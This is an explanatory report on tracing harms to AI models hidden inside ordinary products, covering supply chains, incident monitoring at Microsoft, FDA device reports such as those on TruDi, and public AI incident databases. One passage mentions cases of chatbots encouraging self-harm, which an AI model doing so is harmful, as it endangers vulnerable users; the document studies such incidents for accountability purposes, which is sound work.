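# Attributing incidents to AI components hidden inside ordinary software

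## What does it mean for software to contain a hidden AI component?

An embedded AI component is a trained model, or a call to one, that does part of the work of a product not presented as AI, such as an insurer's claims system, a web browser, a job portal or a phone's message filter. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to data, so a rule that a programmer wrote by hand, such as "hold every claim above €10,000", does not count. To attribute harm caused by such a product, an investigator has to establish whether a model was involved, which model it was, and whether the harm would have happened without it. This is difficult largely because the person harmed, the organisation that used the product and the firm that trained the model each hold a different part of the record and may have no dealings with one another.

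An AI component is hidden when someone with a reason to know about it does not. This is usually the person affected by it, sometimes the organisation using the product, and occasionally the firm selling it. Few of these components are strictly secret. A vendor may, for example, describe its model in a press release that the people affected never read.

### The firms in the chain

The *model provider* supplies the model, the *integrator* builds it into a product, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product. The firms and components through which a model's output reaches the person it affects make up an *AI supply chain*. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a developer that makes a tool for checking lung X-rays for signs of cancer, and buys a voice recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate comments into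 the report. For the dictation feature, the voice company is the model provider, the developer is the integrator and the hospital is the deployer. The hospital knows it has a cancer detector but could easily overlook the voice model.

Real chains are often longer, with several integrators each building on the one before. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, also count cloud companies, data suppliers and intermediaries that never deal with the public, and note that one firm can fill several roles at once.

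Firms commonly buy AI models from outside suppliers. In 2024, a third of the AI uses that UK financial firms reported came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Tech Monitor reported that 46% of firms in the survey only partly understood the AI they used, and that the lack of familiarity was most pronounced where firms relied on third-party systems. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 European insurers that answered the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. When announcing the results, EIOPA (2026) added that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished tools or building on pre-trained models. All these figures leave out AI components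 that nobody at the firm knows about, so the true share is probably higher.

### Four ways to hide a model

The simplest arrangement is a direct call, in which the product's code sends a request over the network to a *hosted model*, which runs on its provider's servers so that customers never hold its files. One request and its output make up a *model call*. Nothing on the user's screen has to change. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes Android apps apart and searches them for traces of AI, including the web addresses of hosted models. The tool flagged 1,366 of 3,819 apps, while an older keyword-matching scanner flagged 603. The older scanner's rules did not cover native libraries, which are compiled machine code, and some developers had placed their calls to OpenAI there. The researchers inspected 86 of the 820 apps that only their tool had flagged and confirmed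 83.

Those counts do not measure how common hidden models are, because Liu and colleagues chose apps whose store descriptions already suggested AI. Their tool also flags an app for a single AI-related component, which can be a data-handling library whose presence does not prove that a model ever runs.

A model is better hidden when another firm sits between it and the developer. The developer buys what looks like an ordinary service and reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. The vendor's servers call the model, so the developer's code contains the vendor's address but no trace of the model. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition and is sold to universities.

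Insurance has a well-documented chain of this sort. Shift Technology sells fraud detection to insurers. Microsoft's *Shift Technology helps hundreds of insurers fight claims fraud* (2025) describes how Shift uses GPT-series models, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, to extract data from documents. Shift Technology's *Shift & Guidewire FAQ* explains that its fraud alerts and scores appear inside ClaimCenter, Guidewire's claims software. A claims handler using ClaimCenter can therefore be relying on findings that Shift produced with the help of an OpenAI model. Neither document concerns a wrongly denied claim. The firms advertise these arrangements, but a policyholder would have to know where to look to learn of them.

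A model's output can also be hidden inside a calculation, where a formula combines it with other numbers to produce a price, a rank or a risk score. Hopkins and colleagues point out that one AI system's output increasingly serves as another's input, and that such outputs carry no distinguishing mark of the model provider. Different inputs can produce the same output, so nobody can reliably work backwards from the result to its source. A value of 0.31 in a database looks the same whether it came from a language model, a statistical formula or a clerk. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes hiring software in which the program that reads CVs, the matching algorithm, the score thresholds and the employer's own settings all affect who gets through.

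Finally, a developer can ship a small model inside the app or the operating system, where it runs on the user's device without calling a model over the network. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, found 320 model files on a single virtual test device running iOS 26.1, Apple's phone software, including 32 for voice services, 27 for ranking search results, 22 for power management and 6 for filtering text messages. The models run silently, Apple ships and updates them, and other parts of the system treat their outputs as established fact. Some models shipped this way are large. According to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, Google's Chrome browser stores, without asking, a file of more than 4 GB for Gemini Nano, a language model that runs on the user's computer. The reporter found the file on their own machine,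 in a folder that macOS normally hides.

### Why responsibility spreads along the chain

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains change the problem. A software vendor of the 1990s might have used other people's components, but it assembled them into one finished product. When services are delivered over a network, each firm still controls its own part while it runs. The firm that sells the finished application has handed over control of much of what makes it work, and typically no one controls the whole.

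The chain may also differ from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a video service that, when it detects a face, sends a request to a separate facial recognition service, which may then trigger a third system that records the person and raises an alert. If no face appears, the firms running the later systems are not involved. It may not be fully clear who was involved until after the outcome, so even an accurate diagram of the product drawn up in advance may not describe the case under investigation.

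They also describe an *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing further along. Model providers do not know what their customers' applications are for, and deployers typically have no access to the model and little information about how it was trained and tested. A fault in the model passes to every application that depends on it, and a customer who notices odd behaviour may struggle to tell where in the chain it began.

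Some firms are still more answerable than others. Cobbe and colleagues say that some supply only supporting services that do not meaningfully affect the outcome, while others matter much more. They want accountability to follow what each firm controlled. Contracts often allocate it differently, because large providers can set standard terms that disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and a small customer has little power to refuse.

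Their paper argues from examples and earlier literature, and does not measure how far firms can see. Later work mostly agrees with it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) puts the limit even closer, at the components a firm manages itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that commercial confidentiality is likely why knowledge of risks stays with the firm that has it, and adds that a firm may not realise it has created a risk.

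*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how little is on the public record. It uses an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations, but the map omits private deals. Coverage is densest around the 36 large model providers where the search began. If a small vendor buys model calls for one feature of an insurance product without announcing it, that is the sort of link the map would miss.

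Sharma and Molamohammadi go further than Cobbe and colleagues, arguing that no single party could see enough to audit a whole hiring system even if all the parties cooperated fully. They base this conclusion on a review of literature and regulation and do not test it experimentally. The conclusion also leaves open whether the parties could audit the system together by pooling their records.

### Presence, identity and contribution

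Attribution has three parts, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

*Presence* is whether a model was involved. Evidence for it can be a file on a device, a request in network traffic, a contract or an admission. Presence can be the hardest part for the affected person to start investigating. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells candidate-ranking tools to large employers, over what Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes as "hidden" consumer reports. According to HRD's *Lawsuit claims AI recruiter compiled covert files on job candidates*, the complaint alleges that the tools score applicants from zero to five, that employers can screen out low scorers before any person reads their materials, and that applicants "may not even know Eightfold exists". No court had tested these allegations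 when the suit was filed. Showing that a product contains a model also doesn't establish that the model was involved in a particular event. The Chrome file proves that a model is on the computer, but an investigator would need more evidence to show that it ran on a given afternoon.

*Identity* is which model and version it was. The coding company Cursor never hid that its Composer 2 was an AI model, so presence was not in doubt. But users spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base model. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi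 through a platform that Fireworks AI hosts. "Composer 2", "Kimi K2.5" and "a model on Fireworks" are all correct identifications, and an investigator may need all three.

The date also matters because the model behind a product can change. According to Microsoft, Shift adopts new models soon after their release, so the model it uses today may not be the one that processed last year's claim. A provider can also make a *silent update*, changing a model or its settings without telling the firms that depend on it. When the model file is on a device, its identity is easier to prove because anyone with two copies can compare them. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 model files from Apple's tablet software with their iPhone counterparts and found each pair identical. A customer of a hosted model has no file to compare and depends on the provider's records.

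*Contribution* is whether the model made the difference. Establishing it also requires evidence about the rest of the system: the other inputs, the formula, the threshold and anything a person did afterwards. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a CV-reading program that shows no bias when tested alone but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Even perfect knowledge of that program would not reveal the problem. Sometimes a model returns a plainly wrong output, but the decision would have been the same without it.

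### An invented example: the denied claim

In this invented example, a burst pipe floods a claimant's kitchen, and the claimant describes what happened in a free-text box on the insurer's website. The insurer uses claims software from firm A, which buys a fraud score from firm B. To compute the score, B sends the claimant's text to firm C's hosted model, which returns a "consistency" number of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. B's formula combines that number with the size of the claim, the age of the policy and the claimant's earlier claims, and produces a fraud score of 74 out of 100. The insurer has set A's software to deny any claim that scores 70 or more, so the software denies this one, even though it is valid.

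The table shows what each party can see if nobody volunteers information and no court has ordered anyone to hand it over.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The text they wrote; the denial letter | The score; the existence of A, B and C |
| Insurer (deployer) | The claim file; the score of 74; its own threshold of 70 | B's formula; B's use of a model |
| Firm A (integrator) | Its request to B; the score B returned; the insurer's threshold | How B arrived at the score |
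| Firm B (integrator) | The text; its instructions to C's model; the 0.31; its own formula | The threshold; the denial; any silent update by C |
| Firm C (model provider) | The version and settings that ran; the text and the output, if it kept them | The formula; the fraud score; the denial |

Only the claimant knows for certain that the denial was a mistake, but the claimant also has the fewest means of investigating it. The insurer can show that the score triggered the denial, but its staff can't tell whether the score came from an AI model or a list of hand-written rules. In practice, the insurer may see more than the score. Shift, for example, says it gives claims handlers a detailed rationale with its findings. A rationale could help the claimant dispute the decision, but it might not name the model that processed the text.

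Firm B comes closest to a full answer. It knows that a model took part and which model it requested, but if C changed the model without changing its name, only C can say which model ran. C could identify the version if someone told it which request to look up, and that depends on what both firms logged.

None of the three can establish contribution alone. Suppose the low consistency number added 16 points to the fraud score. With a number showing a fully consistent account, the claim would have scored 58 and the insurer would have paid. If the low number added only 2 points, the claim would have scored 72 and the insurer would have denied it anyway. Telling these cases apart requires the number of points added, which only B can calculate, and the insurer's cutoff score, which only the insurer and A know. The insurer and B could work it out together in an afternoon, but neither has an obvious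 reason to try, since the insurer does not know that there is a model to ask about and B does not know that anyone denied a claim.

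## How does anyone find out that a model was involved in a harm?

Somebody has to notice that a decision was wrong, and somebody has to connect it to a model. The claimant in the invented insurance example can notice the wrong decision but can't connect it to a model.

Automated monitoring at the firm that runs the model can reveal its involvement in a harm, as can a complaint, a member of staff, a journalist or a lawsuit. There are no good figures for how much each contributes overall. The best evidence comes from two unusual settings. Microsoft's cloud business keeps detailed records of its own incidents, and medical device manufacturers in the United States have to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to a regulator that publishes the reports.

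### What automated monitors catch

An automated monitor is a program that watches a running service and opens a ticket for an engineer when some measurement crosses a limit. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a ticket from a Microsoft monitor that raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. The ticket lists the failures by type, and engineers could see from it that the cause was expired access keys. The list includes several calls to ChatGPT, so nobody had to investigate whether the service used a model.

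The researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft, used the company's internal incident database. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's GPT models and sells access to them. They collected incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that engineers had already resolved or contained, and treated an incident as related to generative AI if it belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in its title. This gave them hundreds of thousands of incidents, which they compared with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Two of the researchers also read a smaller set of severe incidents that had detailed accounts of the cause, and manually sorted them by symptom, cause and fix.

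People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for the other services. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers. The monitors were also less reliable for generative AI, where 11.0% of the incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

The services were new, which partly explains the gap. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. The data end in February 2024, so the gap may well have narrowed since.

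Improving monitors that count failed calls would solve only part of the problem, because they count a wrong answer as a success. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned a result without any error, but the result was bad because the model had produced poor content or a content filter had misfired. It was often users who noticed.

Even after someone notices a bad output, the model may not be the cause. A worn-out processor can make a working model produce gibberish, and Chen and colleagues list wrong settings, code bugs and misuse by the customer as other possible causes. On average, engineers took 1.12 time units to contain a generative AI incident and 0.65 for other incidents. (Company policy kept the real units out of the paper.) These engineers had the logs and could ask colleagues on other teams, while someone who buys software from a Microsoft customer has no access to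 either.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the 38.3% figure as a sign of gaps in automated monitoring. That is a fair reading for the firm that runs the model, but the figure is little evidence about products further down the chain. The study behind the figure found incidents by looking for generative AI services, so someone had already connected every case to a model. A customer who files a ticket about Microsoft's GPT service also knows they are using a model. The incidents in this database are problems with the service, and they may not have hurt anybody. Among the severe incidents, 49.8% were slow or unavailable services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Nobody would open a ticket at Microsoft about a wrongly denied insurance claim unless they already suspected the model.

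In the invented example, firm C's monitors would have recorded a normal-looking request that arrived, got back a number between 0 and 1, and finished on time.

Providers also monitor what goes in and out of their models. Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that screen requests and outputs in real time, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. All of these look for content that breaks the provider's rules or appears harmful, but a consistency score of 0.31 breaks no rules and looks harmless on its own. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every potential sign of harm, and that detection may depend entirely on reports from the people affected when the effects are spread thinly over many people.

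### Complaints and staff reports

Someone who complains usually knows about the harm but may know nothing about the model. Sidhu and colleagues count as complaints everything from bug reports sent to the firm using the product to police reports and news stories, some of which later enter public AI incident databases. The complaint describes what the person saw, such as a denied claim or a wrong diagnosis. It leads to a model only if whoever receives it asks how the output was produced and can find out.

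Even inside one company, getting a report to the right team takes extra work. At Microsoft, monitor-generated tickets reached the right team at the first attempt 90.7% of the time, largely because the monitor put the name of the failing service in the title. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents that people reported. The difference is modest, but everyone involved worked for the same firm. The claimant's complaint would have to go from the insurer to A, then to B and then to C, and each firm would have to decide that the problem was not its own before passing it on.

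Users sometimes find a trace of the model in the product, as Cursor's users did when they spotted references to Kimi. They are most likely to find one when the model produces text or code that people read, since a score in a database contains no such trace.

Staff who work with a product every day are better placed to notice that it performs badly, but they may have no reason to tell anyone. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital triage tool that doctors don't find useful. The doctors may ignore the tool, which protects their own patients. But people don't ordinarily report a tool for being useless, so the manufacturer, the regulator and other hospitals don't hear about the problem.

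When people do report a problem, they sometimes name the model. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received a report that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, a program that helps analyse fetal ultrasound images, was "faulty" and attached labels to the wrong body parts. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) quotes the report, which did not mention any harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said the report did not indicate any safety issue. Whoever filed it did not have to discover that the product contained a model, because its purpose is to recognise things in images.

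People can also wrongly blame the model, or a firm can say that they have. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that it had reviewed all 16 and that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, and declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Outsiders can't check whether the monitors failed 16 times or once, and Medtronic, which has the best evidence, also has the strongest interest in the answer.

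### Counting AI failures in medical devices

Harm from AI components should be easiest to count in medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA, which has published the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. The FDA also publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, which had 1,357 entries by the time of the Reuters investigation. In principle, anyone can match the list to the reports.

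In practice the matching is laborious. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, examined the databases of 20 regulators as of May 2025 and found that most did not mark which devices used AI, mainly because the standard vocabularies for naming device types have no terms for AI. For an earlier review of adverse events, members of the same team tried to find the relevant reports with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough and they had to screen reports by hand.

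The FDA's list helps, but Ong and colleagues could not tell what qualifies a device for it, and they doubted that some entries belonged there. The FDA compiles the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says it is not comprehensive. A device that contains a model could therefore be missing from the list because its manufacturer described it in other words. In many countries it is up to the manufacturer to report that a device uses AI, and Ong and colleagues warn that marketing and the hope of investment may influence what manufacturers claim.

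One early count covered 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021. According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of evidence on the safety of AI in healthcare, 16% of the reports described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care, and 4% described near misses. The people who did the count had to work out for themselves which devices used machine learning. They gathered 508 candidates from published lists, searched MAUDE for them, and then read the approval documents and marketing material of every device that turned up. They dropped a device if neither mentioned machine learning.

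The 266 reports covered 25 devices, and a single mammography device accounted for 184 of them. Problems with the data going into the device accounted for 82% of the reports, while errors in the algorithm accounted for 25 reports, or about 9%. A headline number of "AI device" reports can therefore overstate how often a model made a mistake. The method also relies on manufacturers to say that they use a model, so it would miss any model a manufacturer didn't disclose, which is the kind that is hardest to find by other means.

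Babic and colleagues used a larger sample. Their abstract refers to about 950 devices, but their final dataset has 823, which they linked to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system for identifying microbes accounts for 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. These two products may have more reports because they have more users or because their manufacturers are more careful about filing them, not because the products are worse than others.

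Many of the reports lack basic facts, and reports about AI devices lack them more often than reports about devices in general:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

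The missing dates matter especially for identifying what was running, because an undated report may not show the software version. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software-version updates.

The fields that reporters did fill in can also mislead. Two of the 943 reports are classified as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor. In one, the caller later made clear that the death had nothing to do with the device, and in the other, nothing indicated that the device was involved. Reporters had apparently recorded what happened to the patient without judging whether the device was responsible.

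In another case, a patient had a scan analysed by HeartFlow, a service that assesses blood flow to the heart, and got a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then investigated and attributed the error to an analyst rather than to the software. A person was doing part of the work of a product known for its AI, which is as hard to see from the outside as an AI component hidden in ordinary software.

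Babic and colleagues distinguish deaths that occur while a device is in use from deaths the device causes, and say that even a death caused by the device would not show that the AI was at fault. The database cannot reliably separate these cases. Babic and colleagues find that it supports few, if any, reliable conclusions about the AI's safety, and want an independent party to investigate serious injuries and deaths before a report is filed. This would improve the reports but delay them, and early warning is one of the main reasons to collect them.

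Counts from different studies shouldn't be read as a trend. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Babic and colleagues found 943 over a longer period, but the list had since grown and the two used different methods to match devices to reports. At least 115 of the 1,401 reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The share in which a model contributed to the problem could be lower, because most software problems have nothing to do with a model. It could also be higher, because a surgeon who sees the wrong position on a screen may report a "wrong position" without mentioning software.

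These figures also can't give a risk per patient, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people used each device. A device with 275 reports could be safer than one with two. Both reports about one remote patient-monitoring system, for instance, described emergency alerts that failed to reach the intended recipients. Nobody came to serious harm, but a similar failure could cause it. *From model failure to system harm* confirms that the literature still has no single estimate of harm from AI that accounts for how much people use it.

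Some failures also can't be detected from any single report. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Babic and colleagues point out that this may not be a malfunction, since one in five such patients should not have the disease. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, it is clearly wrong. Someone has to put the cases together to notice this, and a system built around individual events doesn't require anyone to do so.

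The hypothetical fraud score has the same weakness. A single honest claimant with a score of 74 proves nothing, but a thousand with scores above 70 would show that something was badly wrong. Only the insurer could collect those cases, and it would need to know which of its denials were mistakes.

### What the report form leaves out

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals submit their reports on Form 3500A. The FDA's (2025) instructions for the form list fields for the brand name, the product code, the model, lot and serial numbers, the person operating the device, and whether the device is available for inspection. There is no field for whether the device contains AI. Reporters can mention AI in the description of the event, but only if they know or suspect that it was involved.

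The American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing reporting variables, such as the broad categories of malfunction, injury and death, contain no details on risks specific to AI, according to comments quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. This criticism is accurate for the broad categories but slightly overstated for the system as a whole, because reports also carry more detailed codes, a few of which concern AI.

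The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. An IMDRF coding guide (2026) includes a worked example in which chest X-ray software fails to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The investigators use device data and hospital information to trace the failure to training data with too few elderly patients who had other illnesses. The problem appears only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve detection of other conditions.

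The guide codes the initial problem as a "false negative result" and the component as "computer software". Both codes would be equally correct for a program with no model in it. AI appears only in the codes for the investigation's findings and conclusions, which refer to a problem with training or validation. So the model shows up in the coded data only if somebody investigates, has enough evidence, and decides that its training or validation was at fault. If the manufacturer never gets the device data, or attributes the event only to "software", the event is coded like any other software failure.

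This year's release of the IMDRF codes adds no new terms for device problems, although it modifies 43 existing ones, according to the release notes (IMDRF, 2026). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the current top-level code for software problems covers both ordinary written programs and AI systems. Because the codes can't be used to identify AI devices, that study, like the others, had to find its MAUDE reports by searching for manufacturer and device names.

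On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform for searching reports about the products it regulates. The agency described its older systems as outdated and fragmented. RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* reported at the time that the new platform would replace MAUDE by the end of May.

This should make reports easier to find, but it does not add information to them. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) told the law firm's clients that the launch does not change the requirements for submitting device reports. The FDA announced changes to the codes on 11 May, but the ones Morgan Lewis describes are country and event codes that the system will no longer accept. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on subjects including how to monitor these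 devices once they are on the market.

A yes-or-no field for AI would be easy to add and would save researchers a great deal of searching. It would show only that the product contains AI, and only if the manufacturer answered correctly. To help attribute an incident to the model, a report would also need the software version and some indication of whether the model ran during the event. Hospitals often won't know either of these, so the manufacturer would have to supply them.

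### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System best illustrates both the value and the limits of these reports. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had been selling the device for about three years when it announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning.

Up to that point, according to Reuters, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury, and afterward it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of those cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose. In another operation, the surgeon reportedly punctured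 the base of the skull.

Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain, and both sued in Texas. Erin Ralph's suit concerns an operation in June 2022 and alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Donna Fernihough's suit concerns an operation in May 2023. It alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi as a marketing tool, went ahead after the surgeon had warned of unresolved issues, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and its reporters could not read much of the supporting material because a court order protects it.

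Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation in which something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and the navigation system or its AI.

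Integra is right that an individual report proves only that a TruDi system was in use. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail and can't be used alone to place blame, and that it sometimes receives several for the same incident. But the system being in use doesn't explain why the number of reports rose from eight to at least 100.

The number of reports per year rose about ninefold between the two periods. If surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, the risk per operation would not have changed. The reports don't include the number of operations, so they can't rule this out. Some of the increase could also come from manufacturers or hospitals reporting more diligently, perhaps because of the lawsuits, or from other changes to the device around the time the AI was added.

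It is unclear whether the model performed the task that allegedly failed. In a post on LinkedIn, Acclarent described software that uses machine learning to identify parts of a patient's anatomy and to calculate the shortest valid path between two points that the doctor chooses. Most of the injury reports describe errors in locating the instruments. Planning a path and tracking an instrument are different tasks, and a product can use a model for one and conventional software for the other. The model could still have contributed by mislabelling the anatomy and confusing the surgeon. An investigator would need to know which parts of the software depended on the model and whether the surgeon was using them at the time.

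The same surgeon performed the operations in both stroke cases, which further complicates any comparison. He had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. None of this shows that he made a mistake, but two operations by one surgeon are weaker evidence about a device than operations by two unconnected surgeons.

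The evidence justifies a proper investigation of TruDi but falls well short of showing that the AI caused the injuries. A fairer comparison would need the number of operations before and after the change, and a record of what the software displayed for each injury.

The lawsuits have brought out claims that would never appear in an FDA report, such as the alleged accuracy target and the surgeon's alleged warning. They can also force a company to hand over documents it would not give a journalist, although a protective order may then keep those documents from everyone else. According to the FDA's instructions, however, private litigants may not use the reports that hospitals are legally required to file, unless whoever made the report knew it contained false information. This rule presumably makes hospitals more willing to report, but an injured patient may have to establish the same facts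 again.

A plaintiff also has to know whom to sue. The applicants who sued Eightfold had learned the name of the company they said was scoring them. The claimant in the insurance example would know only the insurer, and would probably see no reason to mention AI in a complaint unless a disclosure rule required someone to tell them about it.

Acclarent had advertised the model in TruDi as "a leap forward", so nobody had to discover it. Reporters and plaintiffs could compare what happened before and after the announcement. If Acclarent had added the same algorithm in a routine software update without mentioning it, the FDA could have received the same hundred reports about a navigation system, and nobody would have had much reason to ask about AI.

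## What do AI incident databases record about models inside products?

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system contributed to harm. MAUDE covers only medical products, but these databases take cases from any industry, so one could include a wrongly denied insurance claim. They record the failures of well-known AI products fairly well but those of hidden components poorly. Almost everything in them comes from public reports, so an editor can name a model only if someone else has already named it.

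### Five databases

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the best-known database, the AI Incident Database (AIID). The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a case where an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The database collects allegations, and its editors do not rule on whether they are true. To decide whether AI was involved enough to count, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

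Volunteers supply the AIID's cases. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some search for them. Editors then group the reports about each event into one incident.

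Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID). *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a copy from 27 July that contained 1,597. In September the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697. The total could be lower, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

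The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of volunteers to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same event, and passes on the groups tagged with AI concepts. OpenAI language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

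In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD says in one place that the monitor adds about 10 entries a day, and in another that it adds 30. Even at the lower rate, the total would now be about 2,000 higher.

Many of these entries do not represent separate events. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to create a new entry, and the software also lets through general stories about trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories.

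The third database is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Its editors collect cases by hand from public sources and accept submissions. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, September 2026) combined all three databases, dropped reports of mere hazards and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The AIID had at most about 1,700 incidents at the time, so more than 1,100 of the 2,872 probably came from AIAAIC alone.

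The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tracker covered 1,366 incidents in March 2026. The tracker has no cases of its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

The newest of the five covers AI agents, systems that take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as producing text. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged them into 487 records, each with a supporting quotation. Only 184 of the records involve actual harm, because the registry also includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated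 before anyone was hurt. Kumar, HN and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

| Database | What it counts | Main source | Size in 2026 | What it records about the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms | Articles from volunteers | 1,597 incidents (July) | Developer, deployer, implicated systems |
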